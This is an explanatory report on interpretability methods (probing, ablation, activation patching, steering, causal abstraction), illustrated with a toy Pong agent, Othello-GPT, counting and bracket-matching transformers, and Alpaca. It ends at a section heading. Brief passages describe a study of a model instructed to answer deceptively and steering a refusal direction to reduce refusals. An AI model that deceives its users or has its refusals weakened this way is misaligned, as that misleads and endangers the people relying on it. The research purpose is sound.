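# Finding Which Parts of a Learned World Model Drive an Agent's Decisions

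## Information an agent has and information it uses

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. A network that acts as an agent, choosing one action after another, usually holds more information about its surroundings than its choices depend on. For example, a network that plays a video game may hold the position of every object on the screen in its internal numbers but use only one of those positions to choose its actions. Finding an object's position inside the network therefore does not show whether the position affects what the network does. To test this, researchers delete, overwrite or shift the internal numbers and watch whether the action changes.

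### Agents, policies and world models

An *agent* observes a situation, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. A program that plays Pong does this many times a second, and a language model that operates a web browser does it once per click. The *policy* is the function that turns an observation into probabilities for the available actions. For the agents in this report, the policy is a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$ when the observation is $x$.

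The network turns an observation into an action through a series of layers. Each layer takes in numbers and computes new ones, called *activations*. The activations change with every input, while the network's weights stay fixed once training is over. A *feature* is a property of the world that activations may encode, such as the height of a ball. A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions, and a feature is often encoded as a direction in that space. If the ball's height is encoded this way, the point moves along one line as the ball rises.

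Researchers use "world model" in two ways. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for something that predicts, specifically an approximation of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$. Other researchers mean a representation of the present state alone, such as where the pieces stand on a board. A broad definition that covers both is whatever information the network holds about the state of its environment and how that state changes, whether in a separate module or spread through the policy.

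Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent must have learned the predictive kind. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is never less than $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Offer it a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first action reveals which of them it is more likely to attain. Enough such choices pin down the transition probabilities, with an error of at most

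$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0$, goals with a depth of 51 sub-goals determine the probability to within 0.1. The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose rules do not change, and it guarantees nothing for agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. It uses only the agent's choices, so the world model it recovers consists of information that at least one choice depends on. It does not show where in the network that information is, which part of it determines a particular action, or what else the activations may contain.

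### Decodable and decision-relevant features

A feature is *decodable* if a separate classifier can read it from the activations. It is *decision-relevant* if a change to its internal value, with everything else held fixed, changes the probabilities of the actions. Let $h$ be the activations on some input and $h[f \leftarrow v]$ the same activations with the value of feature $f$ set to $v$. The effect on action $a$ is

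$$\Delta(a) = \pi(a \mid h[f \leftarrow v]) - \pi(a \mid h),$$

and the feature is decision-relevant in that situation to the extent that $\Delta(a)$ differs from zero for some action. The definition is relative to a situation and to a replacement value. A driving agent's reading of a traffic light may matter at a junction and nowhere else. It is also something of an ideal, because features in a real network share the same numbers and no known tool alters one of them perfectly cleanly.

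A toy agent is enough to pull the two properties apart. It plays a game like Pong, in which it must move its paddle up or down to meet a ball. Its last layer holds two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is +1 when the ball is high and −1 when the ball is low; the second, $h_2$, does the same for the opponent's paddle. During training the opponent tracks the ball perfectly, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal. The agent moves up if $h_1 + 2h_2$ is above 0 and down otherwise. It never makes a mistake in training, and its score gives no hint of which number carries the greater weight. (For a version with graded probabilities, let the agent move up with probability $1/(1+e^{-(h_1+2h_2)})$, which comes to 0.95 when both numbers are +1.)

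### Probing

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a feature from activations. The experimenter runs the network on many situations, records the activations at one layer, labels each record with the true value of the feature and fits the probe to these pairs. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where fitting sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a class. Fitting the probe does not change the network. On the toy agent, one probe reads the ball perfectly from $h_1$ and another reads the paddle perfectly from $h_2$. A third would read the ball from $h_2$ just as well, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal in training, so naming $h_1$ after the ball and $h_2$ after the paddle may be a mistake.

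High accuracy can also come from the probe's own capacity to learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by training probes on two tasks. The real task was to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. In the *control task*, every word in the vocabulary received one of the same 45 tags at random, and the probe had to memorize which. The activations could help with this only by identifying the word. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have learned almost any labelling of the words,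 so its 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this design because giving each word a random tag makes an unnatural task. "Love" would always be a noun or always a verb, whatever the context, and the ideal solver would only memorize tags. This is a strong objection to random labels as an all-purpose baseline, but a weaker one to a control built around a particular shortcut that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of the second kind. Its probes predict whether a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position.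 All 50 probes at the layers studied scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

High accuracy from a selective probe shows that the information is present at that layer in an accessible form. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for that probe. Neither result shows whether the agent uses the information. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend using probes to generate hypotheses for causal tests, and list "the model uses P" among the claims that a probe cannot support.

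Two experiments from September 2026 measured the gap between the information a model has and the information it uses. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found that a probe could best read a user's expertise from a language model's activations at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the output. The influence on the output began only near layer 36, where the information was much harder to decode. This result comes from one model and 28 base conversations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model instructed to answer deceptively. The team split the activations into thousands of simpler features and ranked them twice, by how strongly the probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only about 12% of the top features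 appeared on both lists. Deleting features that appeared on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for features that only the probe weights heavily and 1% for random ones. When the team built the rankings on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, with random features still at 1%. The order stayed the same, but the features that only the probe weights heavily still affected the answers more than random ones did.

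### Ablation

*Ablation* removes something from the activations and lets the rest of the computation run. Zero ablation sets the chosen numbers to 0, while mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. For a unit that is usually near 7, a value of 0 is as strange as a value of 14. In the toy agent, if high and low balls are equally common, both averages are 0, so the two methods are the same.

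Setting $h_1$ to zero changes the sum $h_1 + 2h_2$ from 3 to 2, or from −3 to −2. Setting $h_2$ to zero changes it to 1 or −1. The sign stays the same in every case, so neither ablation changes any action. An experimenter who ran only these two ablations would conclude that the agent uses neither the ball nor the paddle, although it has no other information to act on. Only setting both to zero together makes the sum 0 in every situation, and the agent then always moves down.

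Ablating one number at a time fails because the other number is enough to produce the same action. Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination, where two causes are present and either alone would produce the effect, so removing one makes no difference. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions on one component at a time systematically miss such causes, and that trained networks contain many of them. One sign is that engineers can prune a network heavily with little loss of performance. Language models also contain backup components that do little until another component fails, then take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. The remaining 30% is usually still detectable if the experimenter measures something continuous. In the graded version of the toy agent, zeroing $h_2$ lowers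 the probability of moving up from 0.95 to 0.73, though moving up remains the most likely action.

Features seldom occupy a number of their own, so a third kind of ablation removes a direction. If $w$ is the direction that a linear probe has found for a feature, the operation

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

deletes whatever part of the activations lies along it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a test of use. They fitted a probe, removed its direction, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated until no linear probe could do meaningfully better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether the network still did its job. The network was BERT, a language model that predicts words, and the comparison was the removal of an equal number of random directions.

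| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's predictions depend on part of speech. A probe can detect the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would give, but removing that information does not make BERT's predictions worse. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, as in its training, removing information about the ends of phrases did lower accuracy by about a point and a half, so a property can be unused in one setting and slightly useful in another. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had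 no detectable correlation with how much the predictions depended on the property. They compared erasing a property with deleting random dimensions because losing many dimensions can itself do damage. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions that BERT has at each position, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much damage.

A drop in performance well beyond the random comparison shows that later computation depends on something in the removed part, but not that it depends on the feature the probe was trained to predict. In the toy agent, a linear probe for the ball fitted on both numbers at once weights them equally, with $w = (1, 1)$, because nothing in the training data favors $h_1$ over $h_2$. Removing that direction sets both numbers to zero and ruins the agent's play. The same procedure for the paddle finds the same direction and does the same damage. Elazar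 and colleagues knew that removal can take correlated properties with it, so they added a check in which they give the removed property back to the network explicitly, retrain the final stage, and see whether performance returns. In the toy case, performance returns in full when the experimenter gives back the ball's position, because the ball is all one needs to play well. The check therefore passes even though the original agent relied mostly on the paddle.

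An ablation that has no effect is even weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues warn that an agent may use information even if ablating it leaves performance unchanged, because copies of the information or alternative routes may sustain the behavior.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces activations in a network with activations from another run of the same network. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard method, which takes three runs. In the clean run, the network processes an input such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves the activations. The corrupted run uses an input that differs in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted input, but the experimenter overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the one saved from the clean run.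 If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that place carries information about the landmark, and the rest of the network uses it.

The usual measure is the difference between the network's raw scores for the two answers, $LD$. The recovered fraction is

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 that it restored the clean behavior completely. For an agent, the scores of two actions take the place of the two answers. (Values below 0 or above 1 do occur, and the fraction becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ to begin with.)

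In the toy agent's clean run, the ball and paddle are both high and the sum is 3, while in the corrupted run both are low and the sum is −3. Copying only $h_2$ from the clean run into the corrupted run changes the sum to −1 + 2 = 1, so $R = 4/6$, or two thirds, and the action flips from down to up. Copying only $h_1$ changes the sum to 1 − 2 = −1, so $R$ is one third and the action stays the same. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one is symmetric, so the action again flips for $h_2$ but not for $h_1$. Here are all the interventions, starting from a high ball and a high paddle.

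| Intervention | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + 2h_2$ | Action | Probability of up (graded version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | 3 | up | 0.95 |
| Zero the ball value | 0 | +1 | 2 | up | 0.88 |
| Zero the paddle value | +1 | 0 | 1 | up | 0.73 |
| Zero both | 0 | 0 | 0 | down | 0.50 |
| Patch the ball value | −1 | +1 | 1 | up | 0.73 |
| Patch the paddle value | +1 | −1 | −1 | down | 0.27 |

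Zeroing only removes the paddle's contribution, so the ball alone determines the action. Patching reverses the paddle's contribution, and a paddle value of −1 outweighs a ball value of +1. This is why patching finds the decisive feature and zeroing misses it. The table also supports Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about yes-or-no measures. Features influence a decision to different degrees, and checking only whether the action changes can miss the smaller influences. No single intervention on $h_1$ changes the action, for example, though $h_1$ supplies a third of the sum.

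The direction of the patch affects what one may conclude. Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behavior back, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. If an action requires two signals together, restoring either one alone does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behavior. If either signal alone is enough, the results reverse. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but the patched location may also hold only part of what the action needs.

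A positive patching result is specific to the pair of inputs used. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden reveals the components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that establish that the answer is a country. Causal abstraction is based on performing the same swap in parallel on the network and on a simpler causal model.

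### Steering

*Steering* adds a direction $v$ to the activations, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where the experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation in situations with some behavior minus the average in situations without it. The main example in the survey by Barez and colleagues is refusal, where $v$ is the average over prompts that a language model refuses minus the average over comparable prompts that it answers. Adding this direction makes refusals more frequent, and removing it makes them less frequent.

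If behavior shifts in the expected way, the direction has causal influence on it. It is less clear whether the feature affects decisions at its normal values, because the experimenter can push as hard as necessary. For example, when the toy agent's ball and paddle are both low, the sum is −3. Raising $h_2$ by just over 1.5 is enough to make the agent move up, and it puts $h_2$ slightly above 0.5, well inside its normal range. Raising $h_1$ also works, but only by more than 3, which puts it above 2, a value that no ball ever produces. Describing the second result as "steering along the ball direction changes the action" would be true but quite misleading. A sensible report includes the steering strength, the feature's normal range, and a check that the output is still well formed. When steering has no effect, the push may have been too weak, in the wrong layer, or along a straight line when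 the network encodes the feature along a curve. Barez and colleagues add that a direction found on one set of inputs may fail on another.

### When the ball and the paddle disagree

Now suppose the opponent stops tracking the ball, so that the ball is high and the paddle is low. The toy agent computes 1 − 2 = −1 and moves down, following the paddle away from the ball. This never happened in training, so the situation is *off-distribution*, meaning that it differs systematically from the inputs on which the agent learned. The agent's internal state is the same as the one in the last row of the table, which patching created by mixing values from two ordinary runs. Patching therefore produced the same action that the agent takes in the new situation. The single ablations tested states with a missing value, which do not arise when the ball and paddle disagree.

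The forecast assumes that the earlier layers compute $h_2$ from the paddle. Patching shows that $h_2$ determines the agent's action, but not which object determines $h_2$, and data in which ball and paddle always agree cannot settle that. If the network computes $h_2$ from the ball, the agent will follow the ball in the new situation and the forecast will be wrong. Finding out which object sets which number requires testing the network on inputs in which the objects differ. Attempts to predict a language model's errors on unfamiliar inputs also need to establish both how the input sets the internal values and how those values affect the output.

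In the Atari version of Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so an agent can use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation of 99.6% between the two heights. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported that agents learned much faster against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only part of the time, which suggested that they were using its paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was. Delfosse and colleagues built readable agents, whose decisions pass through named quantities, and found one that chose its moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then took ordinary deep networks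 trained on the normal game and made the opponent invisible but still active. The networks' scores fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the image that a network's output is sensitive to, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, and so had not revealed how heavily the networks depended on the opponent. When the readable agents were retrained without access to the opponent's position, they played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden, so tracking the ball was enough for the task.

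The toy agent would not necessarily have collapsed. If hiding the paddle set $h_2$ to 0, the sum would reduce to $h_1$ and the agent would play perfectly using only the ball. Either the real networks had much less information about the ball to use, or they did not represent the missing paddle as zero. For instance, if the toy agent represented a missing paddle as a low one, $h_2$ would stay at −1 and the agent would move down wherever the ball went. The score on the modified game is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

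## Small models that track a board, a count or brackets

Unlike the toy agent's two numbers, the values inside a trained network have no labels. Researchers get closest to having labels with small networks trained on games and puzzles, because a short program can compute the true state of the world at every step. They then know exactly what a probe should read and how the network should respond to an edit.

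### Reading and editing an Othello board

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 grid that starts with four discs in the center. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. The legal moves therefore depend on the disc colors on many squares, which depend on the earlier moves.

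Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of moves so far, with no picture or description of the board. Because the moves were random, there was no strategy to learn, and the ideal output gives every legal move the same probability. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In a transformer, each item in a sequence has its own activations at every layer, and an operation called *attention* passes information between items. Othello-GPT has 8 layers with 512 activations per move.

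The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed from training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty never got below 20% error, but a probe with a hidden layer got down to 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error of about 25% on an untrained network, so the probe was probably not working out the board by itself. Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this representation of the board. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different state, and let the computation continue. They did this at five successive layers, since a later layer could otherwise restore the old state from information that the edit had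 missed.

They scored each edit by comparing the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. For boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These boards never appeared in training, so the network could not have memorized which moves go with them.

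A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Whether a disc is black depends on whether it is "mine" or "yours" and on whose turn it is, and the answer flips if either changes. A linear probe can't compute this with a weighted sum. With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. Editing also became simpler, because adding the "mine" direction to the activations was enough to turn a "yours" square into a "mine" square. This left 0.10 errors, against 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02, against 2.73.

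### One board or many local rules

These edits show that the network uses the board, but not how it computes the board or whether every prediction depends on it. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board. This happened more often as the game went on, even when they checked only the squares that make the legal moves legal. Few squares are empty by then and many of those are playable, so a cruder rule may be enough to predict legal moves. But edits still worked at this stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. The network may well have more than one way to reach the same prediction.

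Later researchers looked for rules in single neurons, the units inside a layer that each compute one number. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours" in the internal board. This rule is only rough, because what a disc on A4 captures depends on who owns the other squares. To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted each neuron with a decision tree at most four yes-or-no questions about the board deep. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

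They also tested whether these neurons have the effects their trees describe. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and zeroed the neurons for one pattern. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value 28.7% of the time when only that pattern made the move legal, and 9.4% of the time when only the other did. The neurons are therefore fairly specific, but the probability usually stayed above that threshold, so something else in the network must also support the move.

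Many local rules could still write to a board with a single format. The usual linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with one vector $r_s$ per square and one vector $f_c$ per state. Their probe scores the claim that square $s$ is in state $c$ as

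$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c,$$

where the matrix $B$ is a linear function of the activations. It reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, against 98,304 for the separate directions, and a larger version reproduces those directions almost exactly. Edits through this shared structure left close to zero errors, even for several squares at once. Edits with the separate directions did equally well, so the causal test cannot show which description is closer to how the network works.

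Networks that learn two games provide stronger evidence for a common format. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on ordinary Othello and a variant, such as one in which a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs. Directions found on one game's boards could edit the other game's boards nearly as well as its own. For the flipping variant, the team also found a small group of components in layers 4 and 5 that selects between the two sets of rules. They steered these components on openings legal in both games. Ordinary Othello's share of the probability on moves legal in only one game rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they steered one way, and fell to 0.01 when they steered the other.

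The findings up to 2026 are probably best explained by a shared representation of the board that many local rules write to and read from. They do not settle whether the models also use one compact procedure.

A network may still fail on unfamiliar games even if the board can be read from its activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language models trained on Othello, with up to 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues had earlier read the board from a network trained on championship games with an error of 9.4%. However, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that a network trained on real games instead of random ones usually fails to treat two openings as equivalent when they lead to the same board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, note that in the same work,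 replacing even a small fraction of this network's moves with other legal moves made it produce mostly invalid games.

A network may also need less than the full board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks that predicted Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. When the board came out wrong, it often still had the same legal moves as the true one. In another test, they gave boards arbitrary labels, trained each network on a few examples and checked whether it treated different boards differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.62, and one starting from random weights scored 0.84. The further training changes the weights, so these results show what a network can easily learn next rather than what it computes while predicting moves. Still, they are a reason not to assume that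 a network will use its board in a new task.

### Counting objects in images

Probing and editing mostly give similar results in Othello-GPT, but they give different results in a counting network that Huang and Chang (2025) studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. The network is a 12-layer vision transformer. It divides an image into a grid of patches and keeps a set of activations, called a *token*, for each patch. An extra token, called CLS, belongs to no patch and collects the information for the final answer. Each of the 1,000 images contained one to ten black shapes, either squares that filled one patch or rectangles that filled three. The network counted perfectly, including on the quarter of the images that Huang and Chang held back for testing.

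The main patching experiment used an image with a square and a rectangle, and a copy without the rectangle. The network answers 2 for the first image and 1 for the second. In early layers, copying the rectangle's activations into the second image changed the answer to 2, as expected. In middle layers, copying the square's activations had the same effect, although the square was in both images. Copying them in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. The square's token must therefore contain information about the rest of the image, which later layers use.

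Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from a single token.

| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the total count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Early | Low | Adds or removes that object from the count |
| Object | Middle | Rising but still weak | Moves the count toward that of the source image |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | None |
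| CLS | Final | High | Changes the count to that of the source image |

They tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens to CLS. A patched CLS token would then receive fresh information from the unpatched objects, which would undo the patch. By the final layers this transfer is over, so the object tokens no longer affect the answer. This is partly due to the design, since nothing in an object token can reach an answer read from CLS after the last attention step.

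The contents of the object tokens in the middle layers are less clear. The probe was tested on ten possible counts, while the main patching test only measured whether the answer moved between 1 and 2. A token could carry a rough signal that there are more objects elsewhere, which would be enough to change the answer in the patching test but not enough for the probe to identify the count. Tests with more objects fit this explanation. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's activations from an image with three objects into one with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with a single trained network. Patching also replaces everything in a token, so it does not prove that the count, or even a rough version of it, changed the answer.

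### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket, called the *top of the stack*. They also tracked *depth*, the number of brackets currently open, and *distance*, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting. In the example, the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

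The networks had two layers, with one attention unit in each. In the basic version, they learned from 10,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a depth of up to 10. When the two brackets in a pair were at least ten positions apart, the networks closed the pair correctly at least 98.2% of the time. Harder versions had up to 40 types of bracket and a depth of up to 18.

Probes could decode all three quantities to some degree. Their readings had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and 0.35 with the true distance, and the probe for the top of the stack was always right. The second layer's attention pattern also showed the top of the stack directly. At a closing bracket, about 98% or more of the attention went to the matching opening bracket, compared with 1.3% if attention had been spread evenly.

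Removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed increasing numbers of directions from the 64-dimensional activations and compared the damage with that from removing random directions.

| Directions removed | Change in accuracy, distance directions | Change in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
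| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Random directions did more damage at every size, so the distance probe's directions were among the least important available. Blocking the second layer's attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the harder versions, compared with 0.014 for blocking a randomly chosen connection.

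This is good evidence that the network closes brackets by looking up the matching one, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use depth and distance. One intervention removed directions from the activations, while the other cut a connection. Sharma and colleagues also found that removing the top-of-stack direction had a far smaller effect than cutting the connection, so by that test alone the top of the stack would have looked unimportant too.

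Timing may explain part of this, because the probes read the output of the final layer and the ablations appear to act there too, after attention has already fetched the type of the matching bracket. In another experiment, the researchers removed the probes' directions from the numbers that determine where attention goes. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.778 with 8 directions removed and by 0.890 with 32. They conclude that these directions help direct attention, which qualifies their claim that the network does not use them.

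The mechanism also varied between networks. One training run produced a network that was about as accurate but did the matching in its first layer. In three of four networks trained to match a verb to its subject, blocking the second layer's attention to the subject reduced the network to guessing. The fourth failed only when the researchers blocked attention to the subject in both layers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested strings that were longer or deeper than those used to fit the probes. The probes' depth and distance readings got much worse, while the networks still closed at least 99.4% of distant pairs correctly. The networks had trained on strings of up to 512 brackets, so the test went beyond the probes' fitting data but not beyond the networks' training data. It therefore shows that a probe can fail on new inputs while the network still performs well, but not how the networks would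 handle strings unlike those in their own training.

### What agreement and disagreement show

If a probe can read a feature and editing that feature changes behavior as the task's rules predict, the network very probably uses that information. Othello is an unusually demanding test because each edit implies a new set of legal moves. But an edit may change more than the intended feature. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin flipped the corner square A1 in the internal board and found that the neighboring square B2 also flipped, which made the network treat a legal move as illegal. An edit can also produce the predicted behavior by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

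If a feature is decodable but editing it has no effect, the information may be left over from a finished computation. In the network that Chawla and colleagues trained on ordinary Othello and the flipping variant, probes at layer 5 and later could identify which game was in progress, but steering that information had a large effect only at layer 5. Alternatively, the information may be incomplete and later layers will replace it, as probably happens to the CLS token in the middle of the counting network. Patching the same feature at several layers helps distinguish these cases.

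A probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the feature. Baldwin trained an Othello network on games in which the players preferred one corner of the board, and a probe identified the corner with 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% on a network that was not trained on such games, because the discs on the board show which corner the players prefer. Steering the preference partly worked, in that the network's top choice moved toward the new corner, but the old favorite still ranked above the other legal moves.

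The opposite result, a strong causal effect with weak decoding, is a reason to doubt the probe before concluding that the information is absent. The first linear probes for Othello failed even though the network represented the board, because they were trained to label pieces as black or white instead of "mine" or "yours". In the counting network, decoding might work for "more than one object" but fail for the exact count.

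A feature can be easier to change at an earlier layer than the one where probes read it best. When Baldwin replaced the network's entire internal board with one from another game, its predictions followed the new board most closely for replacements at layers 4 and 5, although probes were most accurate at layer 6. An edit that fails at the layer with the most accurate probe therefore does not show that the network ignores the feature. The edit also has to be tried at earlier layers, where the network may still be using it.

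## Matching a network to a simpler causal model: the price-comparison task

In the Othello experiments, researchers changed one square at a time and checked the network's moves against the rules of the game. Most tasks have no such rules for a network's internal values, so researchers write a small program that the network might be running and use that instead. *Causal abstraction* is the claim that a network implements a simpler causal model, a set of variables with rules for computing each one from the others. To test this claim, researchers make matching changes to the network and the simpler model, then compare their answers.

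Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, ran this test on Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $3.00 and $8.00, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time when the two amounts were $2.50 to $7.50 apart. They left out narrower and wider ranges because Alpaca made too many errors on them.

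### Two yes-or-no variables

Let $x$ be the price, $l$ the lower bound and $u$ the upper bound. The simplest procedure makes two checks and combines them:

$$A = [x \ge l], \qquad B = [x \le u], \qquad \text{answer} = \text{yes if both } A \text{ and } B \text{ hold, otherwise no}.$$

Wu and colleagues compared this causal model with three others. The first computes only $A$ as a separate step and does the rest at the end. The second finds the midpoint of the bounds and checks whether the price is within half a bracket's width of it. The third carries the two bounds forward as a single unit and compares the price with them at the end. All four models answer every prompt correctly, so we cannot tell which one Alpaca resembles from its answers to ordinary prompts.

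### Swapping one variable between two runs

An *interchange intervention* replaces the value of one variable in a base run with its value from a source run. This is called activation patching when done on the network. Applying the same intervention to the causal model gives a prediction of the patched network's output.

| Run | Bounds | Price | $A$: at or above the lower bound | $B$: at or below the upper bound | Answer |
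|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.00 to 8.00 | 9.50 | yes | no | no |
| Source | 2.00 to 7.00 | 1.00 | no | yes | no |
| Base with $B$ from the source | 3.00 to 8.00 | 9.50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Base with $A$ from the source | 3.00 to 8.00 | 9.50 | no | no | no |

Both prompts get a "no" on their own, one because the price is too high and the other because it is too low. Swapping $B$ changes the causal model's answer to "yes". If some part of Alpaca's activations carries $B$ and nothing else, copying that part from the source run should make Alpaca accept a price of 9.50. Copying the source run's answer could not have this effect, because that answer is "no".

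*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. For $N$ pairs of a base input $b_i$ and a source input $s_i$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network}(b_i \text{ patched from } s_i) = \text{causal model}(b_i \text{ with the variable from } s_i)\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ.

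### Learning where a variable is

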